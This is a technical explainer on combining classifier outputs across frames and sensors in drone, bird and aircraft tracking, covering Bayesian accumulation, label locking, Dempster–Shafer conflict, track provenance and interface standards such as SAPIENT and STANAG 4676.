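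Another correction is to use fewer frames and choose ones that differ. Li and Guivant (2020), in *Efficient and accurate object detection with simultaneous classification and tracking*, combine only key frames that show an uncertain object from very different views. *Robust Fusion for Bayesian Semantic Mapping* (2023) instead gives less weight to repeated observations and to frames in which the network's uncertainty is high. Velez and colleagues had the robot move to a more informative position. A fixed radar or camera can't move, but it gets a new view when the target turns.

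The geometric mean is the most cautious option. It divides the accumulated evidence by the number of frames, so a track of any length counts as much as a single frame. For the seven "drone" and three "bird" labels, it gives odds of (7/3)^0.4, or a 58 percent probability of "drone".

Calibrating the classifier on single frames does little to make the combined confidence more accurate. Marques and colleagues tested this with programs that label indoor scenes. For one program, conventional calibration reduced the error in single-image confidence from 0.124 to 0.114, on a scale where zero is perfect, but the error in the combined map barely changed, from 0.451 to 0.450. When they instead adjusted the scores to make the combined result accurate, the map's error fell to 0.176, but the single-image error rose to 0.546. A display that shows both the latest frame's score and the track's score needs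 a separate calibration for each, because scores made less confident for multiplication would mislead anyone who read them one at a time.

### The delay after a real change

Accumulated evidence delays the correct classification when the object on the track changes. Suppose the classifier processes 50 frames of a drone and outputs "drone" 35 times and "bird" 15 times, as it would on average. The odds for drone reach (7/3)²⁰, or about 23 million to 1. The track then swaps to a gull. Each frame of the gull removes, on average, as much evidence as a frame of the drone added, so the odds take about 50 frames to return to even. After 25 frames of the gull, they are still nearly 5,000 to 1 for drone.

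The delay is five seconds at ten frames a second, but more than eight minutes on a radar that updates every ten seconds. Giving correlated frames less weight doesn't shorten the delay, because it reduces the evidence on both sides by the same factor.

A forgetting factor reduces the weight of old evidence. Let L be the logarithm of the odds for drone, and let ℓₜ be the evidence from frame t, which is +0.85 for a "drone" label and −0.85 for a "bird" label. Plain accumulation adds each ℓₜ to the total. With a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1, the software first shrinks the old total:

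new L = λ × old L + ℓₜ.

With λ at 0.9, a frame from ten frames ago has about 35 percent of its original weight. *Integrated Gaussian Processes for Robust and Adaptive Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) applies this weighting to a tracker's estimates of its settings, but not to each track's class probabilities. The table shows how the same weighting would affect the drone that becomes a gull, using average evidence and assuming independent frames.

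| Forgetting factor | Odds for drone after 50 drone frames | Gull frames needed to return to even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no forgetting) | 23 million to 1 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 650,000 to 1 | 33 |
| 0.9 | 29 to 1 | 7 |
| 0.7 | 3 to 1 | 2 |

With a factor of 0.9, the weights of all past frames add up to at most ten. The confidence therefore levels off near 97 percent, the figure for ten independent frames, however long the drone stays in view. The shorter memory also brings back some flicker. Even if the object never changes, the leading label would be wrong in roughly 3 or 4 percent of frames, because a short run of errors can outweigh what remains of the earlier evidence.

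Some robot maps cap the accumulated evidence instead. These maps store the odds that each small block of space is occupied, and they have the same problem when something moves. *Online Mapping and Motion Planning under Uncertainty for Safe Navigation* (2020) notes that reversing a block's state takes as many observations as established it. *OHM* (2022) makes the same point about evidence that accumulates without limit, and *ROG-Map* (2023) sets upper and lower bounds on the log-odds so that the map can adapt. A tracker that capped its confidence at 97 percent would need about ten frames to bring the gull's odds back to even.

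The best memory length depends on the object. A long memory works well for a distant ship that gives a few poor frames a minute and can't be confused with its neighbors, but badly for a drone among gulls, where track swaps are likely. Designers can also link the memory to the tracker, so that when two tracks cross or a track resumes after a gap, the software starts a new calculation from even odds and keeps the old one in the record. The crew would then see a less certain label when the old evidence might belong to another object.

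### Label locking

The system that Mishra and colleagues built implements hysteresis by locking a label. The software keeps the labels and scores from the last five frames it classified, and locks a label that appears at least three times with an average score above 0.6. It then outputs that label whatever the individual frames show, and ignores frames labelled "unknown". A new label can replace the locked one only if it also appears at least three times in the last five frames and its average score is more than 0.05 higher than the locked label's.

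The lock and the vote worked much better together than separately. The system labelled 64.75 percent of signs correctly from single frames, barely more with the vote alone, and 75.33 percent with both. Locking on confidence alone did worse because it often made an early mistake permanent.

The ten-point gain did not carry over to another system, so a designer can't assume it will appear elsewhere. When the researchers added their tracking, stabilizing and filtering steps to a rival sign reader, its accuracy fell from 72.90 to 66.98 percent. The lock may not have caused the decline, since one of the filters relabelled 13.4 percent of the rival's detections "unknown" and the tracker dropped another 7.4 percent.

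Locking removes flicker by keeping the label fixed, which also preserves errors. Suppose the drone-and-bird classifier's scores are always high enough to lock. The track then keeps the first label to appear three times. If the object is a drone and the frames are independent, it will be locked as "bird" about 16 percent of the time. Correlated errors would raise that figure toward 30 percent. In the road trial, the system classified about five frames a second, so a lock could form within a second.

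Mishra and colleagues give an example of a wrong label that could last. Their classifier labelled a large decorative roadside board a "direction" sign with a score of 0.89, and they say the system would lock that label. Another label would need an average score above 0.94 to replace it.

Under this rule, a label locked at 0.95 or higher will stay for the life of the track unless the software later lowers the stored score. A replacement would need an average score above 1, which is impossible. If a track locked as "drone" at 0.96 and then swapped to a gull, the screen would still show "drone", and the flip rate would be zero, even if every new frame scored 0.99 for "bird".

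Once an object's class is settled, Li and Guivant's tracker passes the label from one laser scan to the next without running the classifier again. This saves a lot of computing, since classifying the objects in a scan took about 260 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, while finding them took 31. Reusing the label is reasonable while the track stays on the same object, because the object's class doesn't change. But if an association error moves a car's track to a pedestrian, no new classification will reveal the error.

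A lock that can expire would be safer. The software could lower the stored score when new frames stop supporting the label, count "unknown" frames as a loss of support, and release the lock after a gap in the track or a close crossing with another object. Each of these changes would bring back some flicker, and the traffic-sign results don't show how much they would reduce accuracy.

### What a smoothed label hides

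There is a good argument for showing operators only the smoothed label instead of the raw outputs. An operator who glances at the latest output of the classifier in the example will be misled 30 percent of the time, while a majority of 11 independent frames would be wrong about 8 percent of the time. Operators can't count labels that change several times a second, least of all on dozens of tracks, but software can. Mishra and colleagues add that a changing speed-limit label would give a car's planning software contradictory instructions.

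The combined result doesn't show whether the evidence was steady or split. With this classifier, the odds are (7/3)⁴ for a track with four "drone" labels in a row, one with seven "drone" and three "bird" labels, and one with 54 "drone" and 50 "bird" labels, because only the surplus of four "drone" labels counts. A display that showed only the combined result would read "drone, 97 percent" for all three tracks.

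In the track with 104 frames, 54 were labeled "drone". A drone should have produced about 73 such labels and a bird about 31, so 54 is very unlikely from either. It is close to the 52 expected if the track swapped from one to the other halfway through. The object could also be neither a drone nor a bird. The Bayesian calculation compares only those two classes, so it will favor one of them even if both fit badly.

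There is a strong case for smoothing the main label so that it doesn't flicker, since the operator reads it at a glance, but the system should still keep the outputs behind it. Beside the label, or one click away, the display should show the share of recent frames that supported each leading class, the number of frames and the period they cover. "Drone, 54 of 104 frames" shows the operator that only about half the frames supported the label, which "drone, 97 percent" would hide. The system should also store the raw outputs in order, because 52 frames of mostly "drone" followed by 52 of mostly "bird" suggest that the track switched from one object to another, while the same labels mixed together suggest a poor view.

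If the software locks labels, the display should mark the lock and show how many recent frames the classifier labeled differently. It should also show when the classifier last processed the object. Mishra and colleagues' system runs its classifier on every third frame and repeats the previous label on the other two, which is harmless at 30 frames a second. But when an object has been behind a building for 20 seconds, or the tracker has stopped sending it to the classifier, an old label looks the same as a new one unless the display shows the label's age.

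## When cameras, radar and signals sensors disagree about one object

A camera's tracker may settle on "bird" after combining hundreds of frames, while a radar following the same object settles on "drone". More smoothing won't remove this disagreement, because each sensor's output is already steady. Conflict is the degree to which two sensors' reports on one object cannot both be right. Labels that differ only in detail, such as "aircraft" and "fighter", do not conflict. A radar's "drone" also doesn't conflict with a missing label from a camera in fog, because the camera provides no evidence either way.

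### Causes of disagreement

One sensor may be wrong. At dusk, a drone can be about as warm as the hillside behind it, so a thermal camera may pick up only part of its outline and label it a bird, while a radar correctly detects rotors. With three or more sensors, the one that disagrees with the rest isn't necessarily wrong. Lefèvre and Elouedi (2013), in *How to preserve the conflict as an alarm*, explain that it may be faulty or working outside its range, but it may also be the only sensor with a clear view of a target that an obstacle hides from the others.

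Sensors can also disagree because they detect different things, such as an object's shape, motion, transmitter or transponder reply. Some navies have built intelligence-gathering ships on trawler hulls. A camera system would label such a ship "trawler" and a signals sensor that picked up its naval radar would label it "warship", though both were working properly. *Intelligent Multimodal Multi-Sensor Fusion-Based UAV Identification, Localization, and Countermeasures* (Tao, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes similar gaps in counter-drone sensors. Radar struggles to distinguish a hovering drone from a fixed object. Microphones can distinguish propeller noise from birds, but they can't easily tell apart the drones in a swarm.

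Sensor reports from different times can conflict even if each was right when it was made. In *Fusion of Cellular ISAC and Passive RF Sensing*, Dickerson, Kearney and colleagues (2025) tracked a real drone with a radar that reported every 0.25 seconds and a network of radio receivers that reported every 3.88 seconds on average. A drone flying at 15 meters per second covers about 58 meters in the average gap between receiver reports. If it hovers and then speeds away, one sensor's latest report can show it hovering while the other's shows it moving fast.

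The sensors may also be observing different objects that software has wrongly treated as one. A signals sensor often measures only direction, so if a warship lies behind an ordinary trawler on the same bearing, software may attach the warship's transmissions to the trawler's track. The crew then sees "trawler" and "warship", the same pair of labels as for the intelligence-gathering ship, but here the reports need to be separated. Martin (2017) insists in *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions* that sources observing different things must not be combined.

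Software can catch some association errors by checking positions. The radio receivers in the drone trial had an average location error of 472 meters and a worst error of 4.8 kilometers. Dickerson and colleagues rejected any report that was too far from the drone's predicted position, given the expected errors. That left 125 of the 206 reports, with an average error of 26 meters. But a gull flying 20 meters from the drone could easily pass this check.

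Deception is a special case because the sensor works properly but an opponent controls what it measures. Peri warns that unencrypted IFF replies and agreed return corridors are inadequate against hostile aircraft that use deception. For example, an attacker might follow an airline route and send a civil transponder code while its radar transmissions match a fighter's. The conflict between the two reports may be the crew's only clue. If the attacker switches off its radar, the conflict disappears, so a lack of conflict doesn't prove the reports are true.

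### Fusing "bird" with "drone"

Suppose the camera's classifier gives an 80 percent probability of bird and 20 percent of drone, and the radar's gives 80 percent drone and 20 percent bird. Both are well calibrated, birds and drones are equally common at the site, and the two sensors make their errors independently. Bayesian fusion multiplies the two probabilities for each class and rescales the products, just as for successive frames:

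bird: 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16

drone: 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16

The fused probability is 50 percent for each class. Two sensors with no information would produce the same result, because each would report 50 percent for both classes and the product for each class would be 0.25.

The crew should respond differently in these two cases. If neither sensor has any information, the crew can wait for the object to come closer or point another sensor at it. If two confident sensors disagree, someone should look for a fault, an old report or a second object. The two cases differ in the Bayesian calculation only before rescaling, when the products add up to 0.32 for the disagreeing sensors and 0.50 for the uninformed ones. If both sensors gave bird 80 percent, the total would be 0.68. Software normally discards this total.

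Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster began and Glenn Shafer developed, allows part of the evidence in a report to remain uncommitted. Each report assigns numbers called masses to sets of possible classes. The mass of a set A, written m(A), is the share of the evidence that supports A without favoring any smaller set within it. The masses in a report add up to 1. Here the sets are {bird}, {drone} and {bird or drone}, and any mass on {bird or drone} is uncommitted because it doesn't favor either class.

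In this version of the example, the camera assigns 0.8 to {bird} and the radar assigns 0.8 to {drone}. Each leaves 0.2 uncommitted. This interprets the original reports differently, since the Bayesian calculation gave that 0.2 to the other class. Dempster's rule multiplies every mass in one report by every mass in the other and assigns each product to whatever the two sets have in common:

| | Radar: drone, 0.8 | Radar: uncommitted, 0.2 |
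|---|---|---|
| Camera: bird, 0.8 | Nothing in common, 0.64 | Bird, 0.16 |
| Camera: uncommitted, 0.2 | Drone, 0.16 | Uncommitted, 0.04 |

The conflict K is the total of the products whose sets have nothing in common:

K = Σ m₁(B) × m₂(C), over all pairs B and C that share no class.

Here K is 0.64. Dempster's rule then removes the conflict and rescales the rest, a step called normalization:

m(A) = [Σ m₁(B) × m₂(C), over all pairs whose common part is A] ÷ (1 − K).

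Dividing by 0.36 gives bird 0.44, drone 0.44 and uncommitted 0.11. If neither sensor provides any information, all the mass is uncommitted, so the conflict is zero and the combined result is entirely uncommitted.

Normalization hides the conflict, as Martin points out. A single sensor with a poor view could also report 0.44, 0.44 and 0.11 without any conflict. A display should therefore show the conflict value next to the fused label. This value measures how far the reports exclude each other. It doesn't indicate why they do, so a value of 0.64 doesn't mean a 64 percent chance that a sensor is faulty.

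Dempster–Shafer theory is most useful when a sensor can narrow down an object's type but can't settle on one. Suppose a signals sensor recognizes a transmitter that both a fighter and a trainer carry. Peri explains that a Bayesian system would normally divide the weight equally between the two types, while a Dempster–Shafer system would assign it to the pair. With the weight on the pair, a radar report of "fighter" would not conflict with the signals report.

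Neither Bayesian nor Dempster–Shafer theory is clearly more accurate. Peri describes simulations in which a Bayesian classifier mostly did better than a Dempster–Shafer one that used masses from a textbook. With a different choice of masses, the two did equally well on average when their assumptions matched the simulated targets, and the Dempster–Shafer classifier did slightly better when the assumptions didn't match. A Bayesian system could also display a conflict value if it kept the separate reports.

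### When the conflict value misleads

Two identical reports can conflict under this formula. If the camera and radar both assign 0.8 to bird and 0.2 to drone, K is 0.32, because the formula multiplies each sensor's "bird" mass by the other's "drone" mass and adds the two products.

The effect grows with repetition. Lefèvre and Elouedi warn that if software keeps the conflict instead of normalizing it away, the value tends toward 1 as more reports are combined. Ten identical reports of 0.7 bird, 0.1 drone and 0.2 uncommitted accumulate a conflict of 0.65, about the same as the single disagreement between camera and radar. An alarm based on that total would eventually sound on almost every long track. They propose keeping conflict only to the extent that the reports differ, measured as a distance between the two sets of masses.

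Distance can count ignorance as conflict. On the scale that Lefèvre and Elouedi use, the bird and drone reports are 0.80 apart, but the camera's bird report is also 0.57 from a radar report with no information. Martin considers this counterintuitive, so he multiplies the distance by a factor that falls to zero when one report is just a vaguer version of the other. The bird and drone reports score 0.40 under the stricter of his two definitions of "vaguer", but zero under the looser one because each leaves some mass uncommitted. A threshold chosen for one of these measures would be meaningless for another.

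The safest approach for a display is probably to calculate K between the current track-level reports of each pair of sensors, without accumulating it over time, and to record a lack of information as uncommitted mass.

### Zadeh's objection

Lotfi Zadeh, the computer scientist who founded fuzzy logic, objected that Dempster's rule can give absurd results when sources conflict strongly. *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Neutrosophy* gives his example, in which two doctors examine a patient. One assigns 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumor, and the other assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumor. A tumor is the only diagnosis that both consider possible, and multiplying their values for it gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The other 0.9999 is conflict. Normalization divides 0.0001 by 0.0001, so the rule gives the tumor a value of 1, meaning certainty, although both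 doctors thought it very unlikely.

Suppose a camera assigns 0.9 to bird and 0.1 to balloon, while a radar assigns 0.9 to drone and 0.1 to balloon. Dempster's rule gives balloon a mass of 1. Bayesian multiplication with equal priors gives the same answer, so switching to it would not help. Both methods rule out bird and drone because each sensor assigns zero to the other's leading class. A classifier should rarely assign zero to any class.

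A common reply is to discount unreliable sources before combining them. If a sensor's reliability is α, between 0 and 1, the software multiplies each committed mass by α and moves the remainder to the uncommitted set:

new m(A) = α × m(A).

Setting α to 0.9 for both sensors allows a small chance that each is unreliable, which removes the absurd certainty that the object is a balloon. The balloon's mass falls from 1 to 0.13, while bird and drone get 0.41 each and 0.05 stays uncommitted.

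Some defenders of the rule blame the way Zadeh set up the problem. The R Project's *Zadeh Example*, part of the documentation for a statistics language, draws on a reply by R. Haenni and models the doctors' reports differently. It gives meningitis and concussion about 49.5 percent each and a tumor 1 percent. *DSmT*, a paper that promotes a rival theory, objects that Haenni solved a modified example and left the original unsolved. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* opposes using discounting as an ad hoc repair once a result looks wrong. This objection is fair, and designers should estimate reliability from past performance before they see the result they want to correct.

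Where no such record exists, Martin suggests estimating a sensor's reliability from how much it conflicts with the others. This method penalizes a sensor that disagrees with the rest, even when it is the only one with a clear view. With only two sensors, the method can't identify the unreliable one, because each conflicts equally with the other.

Other researchers replace the rule itself with one that redistributes the conflict. One such rule, PCR6, divides each conflicting product between the two classes that produced it, in proportion to their masses. The 0.81 of conflict between bird and drone splits evenly, while the 0.09 between bird and balloon splits nine to one in favor of bird. The final masses are 0.486 for bird, 0.486 for drone and 0.028 for balloon. Dezert, Tchamova and Han give the same figures for the doctors in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*.

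Dezert and colleagues also built Zadeh's example as an electrical circuit. Three lights stood for the three diagnoses, and the current through each light stood for the mass of that diagnosis. When both sources fed the lights together, the currents were in the proportions 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, which are the averages of the two reports. They concluded that Dempster's rule does not agree with physical fusion in this case. But currents add when circuits join, so the design guaranteed an average. The result doesn't show that averaging is the right way to combine evidence about a patient or an aircraft.

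### Conflict-discounted fusion in an anti-drone system

Discounting and averaging come together in Suttorp, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation*. Their software first calculates the conflict between a color camera and a thermal camera. In its standard setting it then multiplies each camera's committed masses by

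η = 1 − K.

The lost mass becomes uncommitted. The software then averages the two reports, giving more weight to the one with less uncommitted mass. The table shows the results of this method and the others for the example of 0.8 for bird and 0.8 for drone.

| Method | Bird | Drone | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Redistribution (PCR6) | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
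| Weighted average without discounting | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Conflict discounting, then weighted average | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.71 |

Redistribution leaves the least mass uncommitted, even though the sensors disagree strongly. Conflict discounting makes the doubt obvious, but an operator still couldn't tell whether the 0.71 came from two clear but conflicting views or from two poor ones, so even this method needs a separate conflict value on the display.

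Suttorp and colleagues tested a system that combines color and thermal video to detect drones. Their dataset had 318 pairs of videos with more than 580,000 marked drone positions, and they kept 91 pairs for the final test. The system had to detect and locate a drone against the background, but never had to tell a drone from a bird. Using both cameras improved the score to 0.670, compared with 0.604 for the thermal camera alone and 0.598 for the color camera alone. The score combines how accurately the system located the drone with a penalty for missed drones.

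The conflict discounting contributed nothing to that gain. Conflict did not exceed 0.00000012 on any frame, so η was practically 1 throughout and the results matched those of ordinary weighted averaging.

Suttorp and colleagues attribute this to the data and to how they recorded missed detections. The drone was visible in about 94 percent of color frames and 99 percent of thermal frames, so the cameras had few chances to disagree. When only one camera detected a drone, which happened in 16 to 22 percent of test frames, the software treated the other as providing no information. That is sensible if the other camera could not have seen the drone, but it means these frames can't produce conflict. The researchers propose counting a weak detection as some evidence for background while still treating a complete miss as no information, but they have not tested this.

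Treating misses as ignorance also increased false detections. On test frames without a visible drone, the fused system correctly reported none 69 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for the thermal camera alone and 94 percent for the color camera alone. A false detection by one camera usually prevailed because the other camera's failure to detect a drone did not count as evidence against it. The trial is good evidence for using two cameras when a drone is nearly always present, but it does not show whether conflict discounting helps when sensors really disagree.

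### Fusing signals and IFF reports

Disagreements about identification are also difficult because the categories overlap. *Fusion of Identification Information from ESM Sensors and Radars* (2023) simulates combining reports from a signals sensor with reports from a radar that also sends IFF queries. It uses six of the seven standard identities, leaving out "pending". When the signals sensor recognizes a transmitter, the evidence counts toward "friend" if only friendly platforms carry it, "assumed friend" if friendly and neutral platforms both do, and "suspect" if hostile and neutral platforms both do. A missing IFF reply counts toward "unknown", not "hostile".

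The model assumes that friendly and hostile platforms never carry the same type of transmitter, which is risky when both sides fly the same aircraft, as they did in the 1991 Gulf War.

In the first simulations, one signals sensor was always right, while another gave a wrong identity in 20 percent of its reports. When a new report and the stored result had no identity in common, the conflict was 1 and Dempster's rule failed because its formula divided by zero, but the redistribution rules still worked. The identification recovered fastest when the software combined the stored result and both sensors' new reports in one step. This requires the software to hold one report until the other arrives, and the held report gets older in the meantime. In the hardest simulations with a radar and a signals sensor, even the best rules did not always identify the object correctly.

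These results are weaker evidence than they may look. The decision thresholds were chosen using the same simulations that were used to judge the rules. The paper also drops an earlier proposal to change the object's true identity halfway through such tests, reasoning that an object doesn't change its identity during a mission. But a track swap has the same effect, and the simulations don't show how quickly the rules would respond to one.

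The paper's categories would also make a poor basis for a conflict display, because the calculation treats all six as mutually exclusive. A typical signals report in the paper assigns 0.6 to hostile, 0.2 to suspect, 0.1 to neutral and 0.1 to unknown. Two identical copies of that report have a conflict of 0.58, largely because "suspect" and "hostile" count as contradictory. The problem is worse with "unknown", because a sensor with no information assigns all its mass to that category and therefore has a conflict of 0.7 with a sensor that assigns 0.7 to friend and 0.3 to unknown. A designer can avoid both problems by treating "suspect" as compatible with "hostile" and "unknown" as uncommitted.

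### What to show when sensors disagree

The simplest policy is to show the label from the most trusted sensor. This works well when the conditions clearly favor one sensor, such as a thermal camera on a dark night. The crew can also easily understand where the label came from. Suttorp and colleagues tried a version of this policy for locating drones, taking the position from whichever camera had the lower estimated error. It scored 0.669, almost the same as full fusion. But their thermal camera's error estimates were barely better than chance at identifying its badly placed detections. Deception is a more serious weakness, because an opponent gains most by fooling the sensor the crew trusts most.

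Silent fusion shows one combined label without showing that the sensors disagree. It suits a crew monitoring dozens of tracks with sensors that usually agree, because the combined label should be right more often than either sensor's label. But it can hide a serious conflict even when the result isn't a tie. If the camera gives a 95 percent probability of bird and the radar gives an 80 percent probability of drone, Bayesian fusion gives an 83 percent probability of bird. The operator would see the same figure if one sensor had reported 83 percent for bird and no other sensor had disagreed.

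A system can show the fused label with a conflict mark, such as "bird, 83 percent, radar disagrees". This gives the operator a usable label and a reason to check it before acting. The mark can't show what caused the conflict, so it should name the sensors involved and link to their separate reports. It stops being useful if it appears too often. On a screen with 300 tracks, marking 5 percent of them would give the crew 15 conflicts to check at once. Designers can reduce the number by marking only conflicts that last for several updates, but this would hide brief conflicts, which may be the only sign of a track swap.

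Withholding the label is best when a wrong one could do great harm and there is still time to collect more evidence. It is much less helpful to a crew that has to act within seconds. A bare "unknown" makes strong but contradictory evidence look like no evidence, and a crew under orders to treat aircraft as hostile until proven friendly may respond by firing. The software must also keep showing the track when it withholds the label. Suttorp and colleagues' system had a rule for withholding uncertain detections, but the rule would have reported the drone as absent, which is much more dangerous than leaving it unlabeled. The fused uncertainty never reached the lowest threshold they tried, so the test doesn't show how well the rule would work.

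For most tracks, the fused label with a conflict mark seems the best default, because it keeps the benefit of fusion and still shows the disagreement. When the leading classes are tied, as in the example of the bird and the drone, there is no single fused label to mark, so the display should keep the track on the screen and read "bird or drone: camera and radar disagree".

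## Recording which sensor said what, and when

A crew that reads "bird or drone: camera and radar disagree" will want to know how old each report is and whether both sensors were working. If two ships report the same aircraft as hostile, the crew also needs to know whether both observed it or one repeated the other. The track's provenance, the record of where its evidence came from, should contain this information.

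Suppose a track is labeled "drone, 0.9". The 0.9 is the confidence. The history is that the label was "bird" until 14:02:10. The provenance is that the score came from the north radar at 14:02:12, while one of the radar's receivers was not working. An explanation would be the reason the classifier gave that answer, such as a rotor pattern in the echo. Provenance is usually easier to get right than an explanation, because software can log where a score came from, but the reasons for a neural network's output have to be inferred.

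### What a usable record holds

Each piece of evidence needs its own identifier, the name of its source and the time of the measurement. The arrival time can't replace the measurement time because reports can be delayed. An aircraft flying at 250 meters per second travels five kilometers while a report spends 20 seconds in a queue.

The record should hold the classifier's version and its scores for all the classes. Retraining can change what a score means, so scores of 0.9 from before and after an update may not be comparable.

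Association decisions need to be recorded because analysts may later have to undo them. Suppose analysts find that a drone's track swapped to a gull at 14:05. They can remove the gull's evidence only if the record shows which detections the tracker added after that time. The record is also needed when software merges two tracks and later separates them. Each track should get its own evidence back, but without a record both may keep all of it.

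The record should also include sensor faults. Otherwise, a crew can't tell whether an aircraft failed to answer an IFF query or faulty equipment lost its answer, a distinction that mattered on the cruiser USS Gettysburg in 2024. When a person overrides a label, the record should include that person's name or post, the time and the reason, so that another crew doesn't mistake an officer's judgment for a sensor's output and count it as extra evidence.

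### Counting one source twice

Suppose ship A's radar produces a report that is four times as likely if the aircraft is hostile as if it is not. If the odds that the aircraft is hostile were even beforehand, they are now 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent. Ship B has no view of the aircraft but passes on the report under its own name. A command center that treats the two messages as independent counts the same radar observation twice, multiplying 4 by 4 to get odds of 16 to 1, or 94 percent.

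The error grows if the ships exchange conclusions. B adopts A's odds of 4 to 1 and sends them back. A treats them as new evidence and multiplies them by its own 4, which gives 16 to 1. B then multiplies its 4 by A's 16 to get 64, and A multiplies its 16 by B's 64. After two round trips, A's odds are 1,024 to 1, still based on one radar report.

Identifiers make the repetition visible. If B's message includes the identifier of A's original report, the center can see that it already has that evidence and leave the odds at 4 to 1. B may also have evidence of its own, in which case the center should remove only the shared part. Starting from even odds, and if the separate pieces of evidence are independent,

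combined odds = (A's odds × B's odds) ÷ odds from the shared evidence.

Suppose B's camera adds evidence worth 2 to 1, which brings B's odds to 8 to 1. Multiplying the two reports' odds gives 32 to 1, or 97 percent. Dividing that by the shared 4 gives 8 to 1, or 89 percent. If the reports are known to overlap but the amount is unknown, using only the stronger one is usually the cautious choice.

A line such as "hostile: one source, ship A radar, 40 seconds old, relayed by ship B" is enough to keep an operator from mistaking the relay for a second confirmation, so the operator doesn't need the arithmetic.

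However, different identifiers don't guarantee independent evidence. Two ships may each pick up an aircraft's radar and compare it with the same faulty library of transmitters. Both then report "hostile" from their own measurements, and both are wrong for the same reason. Recording the version of the library or classifier lets an analyst find the common cause.

### What present systems carry

SAPIENT is a British interface that lets sensors from different makers send reports to shared fusion software. According to *SAPIENT networked autonomous sensing*, the UK Ministry of Defence has adopted it as its counter-drone standard, and NATO is adopting it as the basis of its own. *SAPIENT Interface Control Document* (Marshall, Faulkner and Mann, 2023) marks every field in version 7 as mandatory or optional. The table covers version 7's detection reports and the separate status reports that sensors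 send regularly.

| Item | SAPIENT version 7 |
|---|---|
| Sender of the message | Mandatory |
| Time the message was sent | Mandatory |
| Time of the measurement | No separate field |
| Confidence that the object is real | Optional |
| Possible classes, with probabilities | Optional |
| Earlier detections behind a fused one | Optional |
| Classifier version | No separate field |
| Overall condition of the sensor | Mandatory in status reports |
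| Details of a fault | Optional in status reports |
| Author of a human override | No separate field |

The list of earlier detections is the field that would show that a detection had been relayed. Each entry must name the sensor or fusion software that supplied the detection, but the list itself is optional. Marshall and colleagues expect large deployments to use several SAPIENT systems in a hierarchy. An entry might then name fusion software lower in the hierarchy, and the receiver would have to follow another link to identify the sensor.

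The standard is now a British Standards Institution document, BSI Flex 335, so designers should check these fields against the current edition. *New milestone as BSI publishes updated SAPIENT standard* (2024) reports that the standard's second version, published in March 2024, added significant new features.

STANAG 4676, NATO's standard for exchanging surveillance tracks, has a more detailed structure for evidence. According to *Multiplatform sensor fusion* (Arévalo Nogales, 2024), each point on a track comes from a measurement or a combination of measurements and links to a set of evidence. A receiver can trace a combined measurement back to the original sensors. The standard also supports merging tracks and stitching broken ones together. Its technical document (NATO, 2014) includes notes on implementing a "Lineage Class". But senders may omit historical information, and Arévalo Nogales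 doesn't specify which of the other fields are mandatory.

The NATO standard has a field for the confidence of a measurement, but sensors can't determine their own errors, so the value must be estimated. Arévalo Nogales proposes doing this by comparing past sensor measurements of ships with the positions that the ships broadcast. His model uses conditions such as distance and the position of the sun, because cameras pointed toward the sun give worse results. If another sender used a different method, the same confidence value could mean something quite different.

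On Link 16, the radio network through which NATO ships and aircraft exchange tracks, normally only the unit with the best data on a track reports it. This rule limits duplicate tracks, but it doesn't show what the unit based its identification on. If ship B takes over the reporting from ship A, B may continue to send A's identification under B's own number. The United States restricts distribution of the detailed message standard, so outsiders can't easily check what else a message can hold.

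Lattice, a command system made by the US company Anduril, stores each object as an "entity". Anduril's *Publish entities to Lattice* includes an example track for a person, with the disposition "assumed friendly". The track's provenance section contains the name of the software integration that supplied the data, the type of data, and the time of the source's latest update. Another Anduril example, for a bird, has the same entries. Neither example includes a classifier score, an earlier label or a list of contributing sensors, but the examples are short and Lattice entities can have other components.

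According to *lattice-sdk 0.1.2*, a guide for programmers, Lattice updates an entity only if the new data have a later source update time than the stored data, so a delayed message can't overwrite a newer one. Designers who want a full history would need to keep the late report elsewhere, since it may contain the best view of the object. The guide adds that other sources, including the user interface, can't edit an entity published this way, so an operator's correction can't silently replace the source's original classification. In the example of the person, the track expires ten minutes after the source's last update, so the label on the screen could be nearly ten minutes old.

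### A confidence value without its context

In *Multi-UAV Tracking Evaluation Using 5G Uplink Signals on an O-RAN ISAC*, Gurung and Sathananthan (2026) tested what happens when tracks and confidence values pass through such an interface. They simulated three drones flying past a 5G base station that detects drones from echoes of another device's routine radio signals. In each run, the software collected echoes for 0.64 seconds at a time, searched a grid of distances and speeds for drones, and joined the detections into tracks. An adapter then converted the tracks into SAPIENT messages for a mock command system.

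The software detected all three drones but had trouble keeping track of them. With each detection assigned to no more than one drone, the three drones had detections in 84, 73 and 54 percent of intervals. They had a track within 20 meters of their true position 77, 13 and 18 percent of the time. In 73.7 percent of intervals, two drones had the same nearest detection.

The software also gave some drones more than one track identifier. It used an average of 1.3 identifiers per drone, and identifiers switched three times per run. When the researchers turned one drone onto a diagonal path, so that it stayed in nearly the same direction as another, these figures rose to 2.3 identifiers and 8.6 switches. Two drones then shared a detection in 97.4 percent of intervals. A drone's identifiers often overlapped in time. When the researchers replayed one run through the adapter, the command system received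 three drones as four objects.

Each exported report also had a confidence value, based on the signal-to-noise ratio in one grid cell. Gurung and Sathananthan calibrated it with only one drone in the air. They define it as the probability that a drone is present in that cell, and warn against reading it as the probability that the track follows a real object or that the track's identifier has stayed with the same drone.

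A receiving system that accumulates the number will make that mistake. Suppose one track gets ten reports, each with a confidence of 0.7. If the system starts from even odds and treats the reports as independent evidence about the track, it multiplies the odds by 7/3 ten times and reaches about 4,800 to 1. But some of the echoes may have come from another drone nearby, and those are good evidence about that drone but little or none about this one. The tracker will probably repeat the error while the drones remain close together, so the ten reports aren't independent either. If the identifier then moves to the other drone, the accumulated confidence moves with it.

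The researchers expect the overconfidence to be worst where detections could most often belong to more than one drone. They propose calibrating a separate confidence for tracks, using scenes with several drones in which the correct match between detections and drones is known, but have not yet done so.

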